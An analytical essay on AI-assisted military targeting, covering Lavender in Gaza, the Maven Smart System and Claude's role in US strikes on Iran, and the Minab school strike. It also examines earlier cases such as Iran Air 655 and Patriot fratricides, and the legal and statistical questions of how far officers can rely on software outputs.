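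The pressure may have come from higher up. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported 1,500 strikes, and Prime Minister Netanyahu asked, "Why not 5,000 targets?" The army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November, it said it had attacked 15,000, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. The essay is an opinion piece and its account of the meeting is second-hand, but the army itself published the 15,000 figure.

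Two majors might each approve a name from a list after 20 seconds. The first major's orders require an independent check, but she skips it because the list has always seemed reliable. She is over-relying on the system. The second major's orders treat the list as sufficient, and his superiors want 100 approvals by evening. He is carrying out a policy of reliance, even if he thinks the list is terrible.

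A report that reviews took 20 seconds could describe either major, but the two need different remedies. Training, a better interface or a warning about errors might help the first major, but would do little for the second unless his superiors changed the orders. The experiments with cadets and drones are mainly evidence about people like the first major, since nobody ordered the participants to accept the advice. Blame also differs, because the second major could take the blame for the person who wrote the orders, becoming what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

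More accurate software could make the first major's mistakes rarer, but under a policy of reliance, its effect depends on how commanders use it. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that with a good system, a high threshold for identification would reduce mistaken killings, while a low one could amount to an indiscriminate campaign. Suppose better software cut the error rate from 10% to 5%, and commanders responded by lowering the threshold until the list tripled in length and the error rate returned to 10%. The number of people listed by mistake would rise from 3,700 to 11,100.

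Over-reliance can also occur in a policy, as when a general orders units to accept every name on a target list because he wrongly believes the list is almost perfect. If he gives the same order knowing that one name in ten is wrong, he understands the list's accuracy and has decided how many wrongly listed people he is willing to have killed.

Kingsley's evidence suggests that policy was the main reason for the high limit on civilian deaths, because a written order set it. The evidence on hurried reviews is more mixed. Practice differed between units with access to similar tools, which suggests that local instructions mattered, and RUSI thinks automation bias and pressure probably both contributed. The IDF's position implies a third explanation, that any unit relying on a listing alone was breaking the rules, which would make this a failure of supervision.

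The documentary *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), named after the Israeli army's acronym for collateral damage, makes the more serious accusation that the killing of civilians was calculated and intentional. According to a website about the film, 24 Israeli intelligence officers testify in it (NAZA Documentary, 2026). *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* (Zlochin, 2026) replies that the film misrepresents a system designed to minimise casualties, and doubts that the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. The doubt about first-hand knowledge has some force against the intelligence officers' testimony, since the IDF's procedures separate those who identify a target from those who decide to strike it, but it has less force against the written order of 7 October.

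### How the Maven Smart System works

The American system is easier to describe because officials have demonstrated it in public. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Google left the project in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir went on to build the Maven Smart System, which brings intelligence and planning together on one digital map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington think tank, reconstructs its operation from Pentagon demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. In outline, a strike goes through these steps:

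1. **Data feeds.** The system collects drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had 179 feeds in 2024 and has reportedly added many since.
2. **Detection.** Computer-vision models label possible targets and put a yellow box around each one. Analysts review the labels and can correct them.
3. **Combination.** The map shows these detections alongside other intelligence and the positions of friendly forces and civilians.
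4. **Ranking.** A user selects a target, and the software proposes aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. It ranks them by criteria such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. **Approval.** A person chooses an option and orders the strike through the same screen.
6. **Assessment.** Users watch the result through the intelligence feeds.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said at Palantir's own conference in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine separate systems (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). He confirmed that the software also suggests courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions.

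A person can therefore go from a yellow box to a strike order without leaving the screen. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* reports that the wider procedure also involves weapons specialists, a lawyer and intelligence staff who keep a list of places not to strike. Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target. The demonstrations cannot show how closely those people examine each one, which depends on the time and staff available.

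CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, gave a good argument for this when he said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. In a ten-hour day, that leaves 18 minutes for analysis. If Maven freed half of the day for analysis, analysts would have 300 minutes and could spend more time on each target than before, even with ten times as many targets. But the figure of half is a guess, and CSIS cites no error rates showing that quality held up.

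### What the language model does

In late 2024, Palantir began connecting Anthropic's language model, Claude, to its software on classified networks. Palantir's documents describe tools that answer questions about uploaded files and assistants that users can instruct in ordinary English. A former technology chief for Maven told Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, develop courses of action, and find patterns in thousands of detections.

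Published accounts disagree about how close this comes to choosing targets. Klare reports that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. Defense One, citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, describes Claude as an add-on that coordinates other parts of the system and does not recommend targets. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that language models are speeding up the steps that lead to a decision, not finding the targets through computer vision.

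These accounts may partly describe the same activity. For example, if an officer asks a language model for the 50 most important radar stations in a database of 400, the model's ranking influences which 50 the officer considers first, even though the model did not detect any of the stations.

Central Command told Manson that its AI tools help generate "points of interest". During the war in Ukraine, American officers used that phrase for locations they shared with Ukrainian forces, to stay just short of the legal definition of a target. Someone still has to decide whether such a point is a lawful target. The Pentagon has since moved to replace Anthropic's models after a dispute over limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

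### Speed and scale

By official counts, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before Maven. The Trump administration's count had reached 11,000 by the 32nd day, and on 8 April the White House gave a total of more than 13,000 for the first 38 days. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) says the total reached 13,000 in about one month, slightly earlier than these figures suggest.

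Staff may have had more than the 86 seconds per target that comes from dividing 24 hours by 1,000 targets, because they work in parallel and may have prepared many of the first day's targets months before. Counting strikes also overstates what the software did. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Manson says that the first day's total was not exclusively due to AI.

An earlier claim, that Maven let 20 people do the work of 2,000, comes from an assessment of exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. With about 20 people, the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. Exercises are a sensible way to test how fast a small team can work, but they do not reproduce an enemy who is hiding, or civilians whose deaths someone must later investigate. A test of speed also cannot establish how many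 mistakes the team would make in a war.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has made a still larger claim about Iran. He said planning for about 1,000 targets in the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, whereas one person had now done equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. That would make each planner 1,200 to 2,400 times as productive. Working 12 hours a day, the person would have had about five minutes per target. A gain that large suggests the two jobs were different, for instance because other people had already checked the targets in 2026. If nobody had, five minutes would be very little time to verify a target.

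Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and a Pentagon official put the number above 100,000 in September 2026, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). These users do many jobs besides targeting, so the total gives little indication of how many people approve strikes.

### Accuracy and overruling

The 10% error rate for Lavender, published in 2024, describes a system from the first months of the war in Gaza and should not be applied to current software. No comparable recent figure is public for Maven. Manson, asked in March 2026 how accurately Maven identifies military targets, described early failures but gave no current rate. In one case, the Pentagon had wanted software that could tell men, women and children apart, but Microsoft's developers found it so hard to distinguish types of object that they reduced the categories to "people"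 and "vehicles". The models later improved, particularly after engineers retrained them on data from Ukraine.

Accurate detection also does not guarantee a correct decision. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) revisits the 2019 American raid on the leader of the Islamic State group in Syria. According to Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were farm labourers on their way home. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is true, the software detected a real vehicle that people then mistook for a threat.

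Shabibi also examined early use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, which increased after Maven was introduced. This gives reason to question the promise that AI protects civilians, but it does not show that Maven caused the increase, because the number of strikes that used Maven remains classified and other things about the campaign may have changed at the same time.

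Death tolls cannot provide an error rate for Lavender either. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* relies on a classified database whose existence the army has confirmed. Its figure is informative about the conduct of the war, but it does not measure how often Lavender misidentified people. If a strike kills one correctly identified fighter and five members of his family, 83% of the dead are civilians even though the identification was right. To calculate an error rate, investigators would have to establish who each target was. Eleven officers told the Times that the Israeli military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, so nobody could properly test the casualty model.

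None of these accounts reports how often officers overruled the software, and that number would be hard to interpret by itself. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and officers reject 50. If 45 of the rejected recommendations were wrong, the officers caught nearly half of the errors. If only five were wrong, they rejected 5% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones, which is no better than choosing at random. To tell these cases apart, an armed force would need to record each recommendation, the officer's decision and what investigators later found at the site. It would also need similar records from strikes planned without the software, to judge whether people make fewer errors with it or without it.

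## Investigations of wrongful attacks: Iran Air 655, Patriot and Minab

Official investigators can sometimes compare what a system displayed with what its users believed, which outsiders have not been able to do for Gaza or Iran. The US military published such findings on the airliner it shot down in 1988 and on the friendly aircraft its Patriot batteries shot down in 2003. It has not published its inquiry into the missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Most public information about that strike comes from unnamed officials, satellite images and a United Nations mission that could not enter the country.

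### Iran Air 655: correct data, wrong report

French and Lindsay say the crew of the USS Vincennes deferred to a computer, while Arkin says the crew ignored good information. The Navy's formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, mostly supports Arkin's account.

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air 655, an Airbus, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. Seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded its own data, so investigators could check the crew's reports against it.

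| | Recorded by the ship's system | Reported by members of the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, about 12,000 feet when the captain fired | Descending, at about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |
| Transponder signal | A civilian code | A military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |

The military code probably came from an operator's mistake. To read a transponder, he had to set the equipment to a particular range. The investigators thought he had left it set on Bandar Abbas while the airliner flew away, and so picked up a military aircraft on the ground. He also searched a list of commercial flights but missed Flight 655, which had left 27 minutes late.

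After the crew heard "F-14", one of them called out falling altitudes for the aircraft while the system recorded rising ones. The investigators blamed his error on stress and an unconscious effort to fit the data to what he expected, which they called "scenario fulfilment". Arkin uses the same term.

Some of the checks worked, but they did not stop the attack. An officer told the captain of the Vincennes that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain acknowledged the remark but carried on. French and Lindsay are therefore wrong to say that nobody disagreed. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft and decided it was no threat. The captain of the Vincennes had less than four minutes between first seeing the aircraft as a possible threat and deciding to fire.

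The investigation concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. The Navy had an interest in defending an expensive new system, but information from the Sides agreed with the recordings.

French and Lindsay still have a point about the transponder code, because the crew gave that one reading far too much weight. The correct data was also hard to use. The large screens did not show altitude, so an operator who wanted to know whether an aircraft was climbing had to compare successive numbers on a small display. According to O'Connor, later inquiries blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel. That is fair, but the design of the screens made the error easier to make.

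### Patriot: wrong labels that crews trusted

Patriot crews made the opposite mistake during the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, when American batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the Tornado's two crew members and the F/A-18's pilot. Patriot classifies the objects on its radar partly by how they move. It misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

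The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found several causes. The Patriot software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were so broad that an aircraft descending towards its base could meet them. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery also lacked the communications it needed to check with other units. Its crew, who had about a minute to decide, believed a missile was coming at them and fired. The missing transponder signal would have seemed to confirm the software's classification, since a missile would not have sent one either.

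The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defense secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. The board found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed badly in exercises and that nobody had fixed it. It also criticised the poor links between the batteries and the rest of the air defences. It said that Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews were trained to trust the software.

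That approach suited the heavy missile attacks that engineers had designed Patriot to counter, but in Iraq Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, apparently all successfully, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose the software recognised all nine missiles and mistook one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, a rate invented here for illustration. It would then have produced 50 "missile" labels, 41 of them wrong. In a war with hundreds of missiles, the same label would have been much more likely to be correct.

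The board recommended giving operators more control, along with new software, displays and training. More control alone would probably not have saved the Tornado, because a crew with one minute to decide, no link to headquarters and training to trust the system's label would approve much the same launches as the automatic mode would make.

### The strike on Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school was inside the same walled compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The building was once part of the base, but the Iranians fenced it off and turned it into a school more than a decade ago, according to the Associated Press (AP) investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Boys and girls studied there, although many reports call it a girls' school.

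The war began on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Bombs started falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and school staff called parents to collect their children. One father picked up his 10-year-old son, drove to a supermarket, and heard the explosions ten minutes later.

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found that American missiles struck the school between 10:30 and 11:30, as YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports. The mission counted seven points of detonation across the school and the base. The first missile to hit the school struck the lower floor. The second struck the upper floor, where children had moved, and killed many of them. Weapons specialists identified the munition as a Tomahawk cruise missile.

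Counts of the dead vary. AP reports the results of the research group Airwars, which spent months confirming names. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives the local prosecutor's figure, and KEYT gives a higher one attributed to Iranian state media.

| Who counted | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars | 157 to 168, of whom it named 157 | 123 named |
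| UN mission | At least 156 | Most of them |
| Prosecutor in Minab | 156 | 120 |
| Iranian state media, in AP's account | 168 | Most of them |
| Iranian state media, in KEYT's account | 182 | 168 |

The last row probably results from someone mistaking the total of 168 for the number of children and then adding adults. The same mistake might explain the "about 180" in Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Iran's early announcements were also inconsistent. Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) quotes one that gave "at least 110" dead schoolchildren, 66 boys and 54 girls, which adds up to 120. Airwars' count is the most reliable because it is based on identified people.

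### An old entry and a note nobody passed on

On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. According to the passage quoted in Lawyers, Guns and Money's *We Own the Minab Strike* (2026), officers at US Central Command had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The UN mission later concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and that the missiles had not strayed from the base next door. Together, these findings suggest that the missiles flew accurately to a place that people had wrongly chosen.

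At least one US analyst had noticed the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an investigation by the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019 using a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. An American official told AP that the people who developed the target did not know it was a school.

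The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old, so there were signs before the error in Minab that the data could be badly out of date.

Old imagery is only part of the explanation. According to The Decoder, the New York Times found that the imagery used was seven years old, so it would date from about 2019. But a Washington Post analysis, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in March, found that the school had separate entrances by early 2016 and that its play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. Imagery from 2019 should have shown both. Newer imagery might not have helped unless somebody looked at it and asked what the building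 was for.

### The checks before the strike

American procedure offered several chances to find the mistake. The following list combines The Decoder's and AP's accounts with Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, an article for the news site Semafor:

1. Central Command probably had the compound on a target list compiled over decades, which military lawyers could examine. They would have removed the building if the entry had identified it as a school.
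2. Analysts reviewed the building repeatedly after 2019, without correcting the entry.
3. The Pentagon keeps a separate no-strike list of schools, hospitals and places of worship. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official who assessed civilian harm, told AP that staff knew this list was out of date.
4. An optional procedure called target vetting tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone started it.
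5. In the last 24 to 48 hours, reviewers should have looked at the target again. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for computer vision to compare old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether they did.

Several of the five checks may have relied on the same database entry. If that entry wrongly listed a school as a "naval facility", a lawyer who applied the law correctly would still approve an attack on it. People requested the fifth check, the software's comparison, only after noticing something suspicious themselves, so they had no reason to request it for a building whose entry looked normal.

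An internet search, by contrast, would have been an independent check. Albergotti cites a Reuters finding that even a scan of Iranian business listings found the school. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs.

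More recent staff cuts may have made the problem worse. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan for reducing civilian harm that included mapping where civilians were in real time. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026, ProPublica). The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff to nine that year, according to The Intercept (2026), and those who remain may not investigate the Minab strike. Bryant said the cuts stopped the centre's work on updating no-strike lists.

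The cuts did not cause the error in the entry, because the analyst's note had already gone unread for about six years when they were made, but they may explain why nobody found the mistake in 2025. Whether a larger staff would have checked this building in time is unknown.

### People, software or both

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blamed people rather than AI. They said that AI mostly helps the military with unknown or moving targets, but this compound was a fixed target that people had listed in advance. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in much more information than the existing human-led system.

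According to Völkerrechtsblog, a preliminary internal report apparently also denied that the technology had caused the misidentification, which it called a "common – but sometimes devastating – human error in wartime".

Later reports were less favourable to the software. By November, according to O'Connor, multiple media reports citing American officials had attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon's findings were still secret, so outsiders could not check how much weight its investigators gave each factor.

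There is little public evidence about Maven's part. Officials quoted in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* said planners used the system to help plan and coordinate the 13,000 strikes on Iran. O'Connor includes the school among the sites attacked in the opening bombardment that Maven made possible. But none of these accounts describes a Maven model classifying the school as a military building. That label seems to have come from the old database.

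A wrongful attack can therefore be blamed on both people and over-reliance. Suppose a reviewer opens the target in Maven and sees it marked "naval facility", a label that people wrote and failed to correct. If the reviewer approves the target because the system looks up to date, the reviewer is also over-relying on the system, since the label is no more current than the entry behind it. But if the reviewer would have approved the same entry from a paper file, the software made no difference.

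Albergotti's claim that AI would have caught the error is also untested. A program that searched current public sources might well have found the school, but one that read only MIDB would have repeated the mistake. Albergotti wrote less than three weeks after the strike, before the formal inquiry had reported, and the headline overstated what the evidence then supported.

It may be too narrow to ask whether an AI system mistook a school for a base. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI could have mattered without creating the faulty intelligence, because it can amplify existing failures. If errors are spread evenly through a target list and reviewers catch the same share of them, a headquarters that attacks ten times as many listed targets in a day will hit ten times as many wrong ones. Maven could plausibly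 contribute to such a strike in this way without misclassifying anything. This does not show that it contributed to the Minab strike, because planners could also have included the compound in a smaller first wave.

"Ignored warnings" are also not necessarily evidence of too much trust in software. If the phrase refers to the analyst's note from 2019, people overlooked a warning from another person. If a computer had issued the warnings, ignoring them would resemble what happened on the Vincennes. To settle the matter, investigators would need Maven's logs, especially any record of whether the screen displayed the entry's age, how long each reviewer looked at the entry and whether anyone opened the evidence behind it.

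The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a first version of the report in April, according to CNN reporting carried by Egypt Independent. Central Command then kept the report, and an official told CNN that it needed further examination because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the system. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released them by late November.

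### The UN mission's findings

In a report published on 17 September, the UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack on the school. It reached the same conclusion about a strike that hit a sports complex and homes in Lamerd on the day of the school attack, killing 22 civilians. Central Command denies carrying out the Lamerd strike.

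The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that, according to the mission, the Americans struck Minab relying on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it. Earlier accounts had not given this reason, but it is consistent with the account of the old database entry. The entry could explain why planners thought the building was military, and the intelligence about the commander could explain why they attacked it that morning. Even if that intelligence was correct, planners who did not know about the school could not have weighed the harm to the children in it.

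The mission considered this worse than negligence. It concluded that the United States directed the strikes at the school while "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". President Trump had said in June that nobody attacked the school on purpose, but this does not rebut the finding, because recklessness does not require a purpose.

Awareness of the risk is harder to establish. AP's official said that the target developers did not know the building was a school. They could still have been reckless if they knew that entries in the database were often years out of date and attacked without checking this one. The age of the Syrian data and Bryant's remark about the no-strike list suggest that parts of the American military did know about such problems. Probably only the Pentagon's records can show whether the officers who approved this target also knew.

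The mission had no access to those records. It used satellite images, video and expert advice, and interviewed 73 people for the whole report, which also covers the Iranian government's killing of protesters. The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the American government did not answer the mission's requests for information. The mission's chair, Sara Hossain, told the Human Rights Council that it had no access to Iran and that further investigation was needed, according to the transcript in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026). The mission's evidence is therefore strongest on what the missiles hit and whom they killed, and weaker on what American officers believed. Its findings are not binding, though courts could eventually use them.

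### What changed in Maven

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has added more public information to the process and tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. By November, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) was describing a new focus on civilian protection at Palantir.

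These changes address the right problem, because under the old procedure reviewers had to notice something suspicious before they asked for a comparison of images. Software that checks every target does not depend on that first suspicion. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for this kind of help. He said that in his experience civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged".

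But Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. Suppose the new software flags a building, and an analyst confirms that it is a school and removes it from the next day's plan. Unless somebody also changes the entry in MIDB, everyone who uses that database will still see the building listed as a naval facility. Something very similar happened in 2019, when an analyst recorded the right information in one tool and it never reached the other.

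The warnings could also become a burden. Imagine a plan with 10,000 targets, ten of which are now civilian buildings. A good checker might flag nine of those ten and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. Analysts would get about 509 flags, and only one in 57 would lead to a real mistake. They would need time and staff to take each flag seriously. The tenth civilian building would have no flag at all, which invites an omission error. (These figures are made up, since the Pentagon has not published the checker's real ones.)

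Public information also has gaps. It is useful for identifying a school with a business listing and a play area that has been visible for years. But a clinic that opened last month in a town without internet access may leave no trace online, and Iran shut down its internet on the first day of the war. If the checker finds nothing about a building in such a town, that is weak evidence that the building is still military.

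### Causes and error rates

A good case report can show how an attack went wrong and which changes might have prevented it. The Vincennes recordings rule out the explanation that the system displayed a descending aircraft. Linking the analyst's tool to the database might have prevented the Minab attack, as might a reviewer using a search engine. But when removing any one of several failures might have prevented an attack, it is hard to say which one caused it. Investigators also know the outcome, so a missing transponder signal or a play area in a photograph looks much more significant to them than it did to a person with hundreds of other things to look at.

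The cases also do not support a general rule that people should trust machines more, or less. A Vincennes crew that trusted its instruments more would probably have spared the airliner, while the Patriot crew needed to doubt its screen. In Minab, it would have helped to doubt a database entry, which may not have looked like a machine's advice.

Case reports cannot provide error rates, because investigators choose cases in which something terrible happened. They rarely investigate strikes that hit the right target, or bad recommendations that an officer rejected. Dividing one known mistake, Minab, by the 13,000 strikes on Iran gives an error rate of 0.008%, but this figure is meaningless unless somebody has checked the other 12,999 strikes. Many wrongful strikes kill too few people, or happen too far from a camera, to attract months of attention from Airwars and a UN mission.

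Investigators would do better to pick 300 of the 13,000 strikes at random and establish what was really at each site. Even if they found no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence), which would mean about 130 attacks on the wrong place.

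## How much weight an output should carry

An armed force that had checked a random sample of sites, including ones it never attacked, would know how often its software was wrong. An officer could then calculate how likely a flagged site is to be military. Suppose a system flags 90% of military sites and wrongly flags 10% of civilian ones. If it examines 1,000 sites and half of them are military, it flags 450 military sites and 50 civilian ones, so a flagged site is military in 90% of cases. If only 100 of the 1,000 sites are military, the same system flags 90 of those and also 90 of the 900 civilian sites, so a flagged site is military in only half of cases.

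The calculation is shorter with odds:

odds after the flag = odds before × (share of military sites flagged ÷ share of civilian sites flagged)

Here the fraction is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. Even odds become 9 to 1, or 90%. Odds of 1 to 9 (one site in ten) become 9 to 9, or 50%. If another system with the same accuracy also flags the site, the odds increase ninefold again, provided the two systems make their mistakes independently.

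| Evidence | Confidence if half the sites are military | Confidence if one in ten is |
|---|---|---|
| One flag | 90% | 50% |
| Two flags from independent systems | 99% | 90% |
| Two flags from systems that read the same database | 90% | 50% |
| One flag, and an independent system that does not flag the site | 50% | 10% |

If two systems take their labels from the same database, they flag the same sites, rightly or wrongly, so the second flag adds no information. Many real systems probably share some of their data. Suppose each system wrongly flags 50 of 500 civilian sites, 25 of them because of outdated entries that both systems use, and makes its other mistakes independently. About 26 civilian sites and 405 of the 500 military sites then get two flags, so a site with two flags has a 94% chance of being military. An officer who sees two flags cannot tell whether that chance is 90%, 94% or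 99% without knowing where each flag came from.

The officer can also provide evidence. Suppose an officer watching drone video recognises 80% of military sites and mistakes 20% of civilian ones for military. If the officer judges a site to be military, the odds that it is military are multiplied by four, which raises a probability of 90% to 97%. But if the officer sees the flag first and agrees with it whatever the video shows, the second signature on the form adds no evidence and the probability stays at 90%.

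This arithmetic works for factual questions, such as whether a building is a barracks, because someone can visit the buildings and count the mistakes. There is no such check for the verdict that delaying an armoured column justifies 20 deaths. If two language models both classify the depot strike as proportionate, they may have learned from similar past decisions to weigh deaths against military advantage in a similar way, and a hundred more such models would add very little evidence. Even agreement among models with unrelated training would show only that the opinion is common.

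An officer should give a program's verdict about as much weight as the reasons given for it. If the program recommends against striking a depot because the school next door has reopened, the officer can check whether it has, but can't check an output of "proportionate, 87%" that comes with no reasons. A good record on cases where lawyers agree is weak evidence that the program is right about the depot.

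### How certain the law requires an attacker to be

The 1977 protocol requires attackers to verify targets and, in case of doubt, to treat a person as a civilian. A similar presumption protects objects that normally have a civilian use, such as houses and schools. The protocol does not specify, as a percentage, how much doubt triggers these presumptions.

States disagree about how much doubt should protect a person or object from attack. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption that people are civilians applied only if substantial doubt remained after an assessment, and that it did not override a commander's duty to protect their troops. The United States has not ratified the protocol. Under its law of war manual, as revised in 2023, commanders are to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are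 military objectives. Lawyers could disagree about whether a strike at 90% confidence, with a one in ten chance of hitting the wrong building, leaves substantial doubt. Neither the British nor the American wording settles whether a commander needs more certainty about an apartment block than about an isolated shed.

Wolf asks what probability is enough but gives no figure, concentrating instead on what attackers must do to reduce mistakes. On his reading, a precaution is feasible, and so required, if it prevents civilian harm that outweighs its military disadvantages, which may include delay, extra staff or greater danger to the attacker's troops. In his example, a better set of indicators would halve a system's mistakes but take longer to compute. That improvement is worth a lot if two in ten of the people the system lists are there by mistake, but the delay may outweigh the benefit if only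 one in 100 is.

A check also saves more people when the list is longer. Halving a 1% error rate saves one person on a list of 200, but 65 on a list of 13,000. A force that attacks on a large scale therefore has a weaker excuse for skipping a check, even if its software is very accurate. Military disadvantage also cannot excuse every skipped check. Wolf thinks that using a system with an extremely high error rate may amount to an indiscriminate attack if the operators do not correct its mistakes.

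### Verification when software supplies the evidence

Wolf's first step is to establish the system's false positive rate, but he uses the term both for the share of civilians whom the system wrongly lists and for the share of listed people who are civilians. A commander needs the second figure for the district where the current target is.

The operator can then check the result against the system's data, though Wolf doubts that anyone could retrace a complex classification in the time available. The operator can also look for a feature that the system has not used. Officers reportedly did this when they checked only that a person on Lavender's list was male, but that is a weak check. If 100 of 1,000 listed people are civilians and ten of those civilians are women, removing the women lowers the error rate from 10% to 9.1%. Some Israeli units reportedly waited until they overheard the person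 talking about a role in Hamas's military wing, which is slower but probably removes far more mistakes. It also misses some real fighters, because not all of them discuss their work on the phone.

Lawyers also differ over whose work the duty covers. Wolf notes that most legal writing illustrates it with a commander deciding whether a bridge or a factory counts as a military objective. Some authors add mistakes of identity, such as the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war, when the attackers mistook it for a different building. Wolf reads the duty more broadly, as covering every stage.

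Israel and some commentators emphasise the wider process, arguing that analysts verify a target in the same way whether or not software proposed it. But the same check lets more mistakes through if more of the nominations are wrong. Suppose analysts catch 80% of mistakes and approve every real target. If five of 100 nominations are wrong, one mistake gets through, and about 1% of the approved targets are wrong. If 50 of 100 are wrong, ten get through, and about 17% of the approved targets are wrong.

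### Which official rules bind

The protocol binds the states that have ratified it, and Wolf thinks its duty to verify targets is probably also customary law, which binds other states too. Official texts specifically about AI are mostly advice, or apply only inside one armed force.

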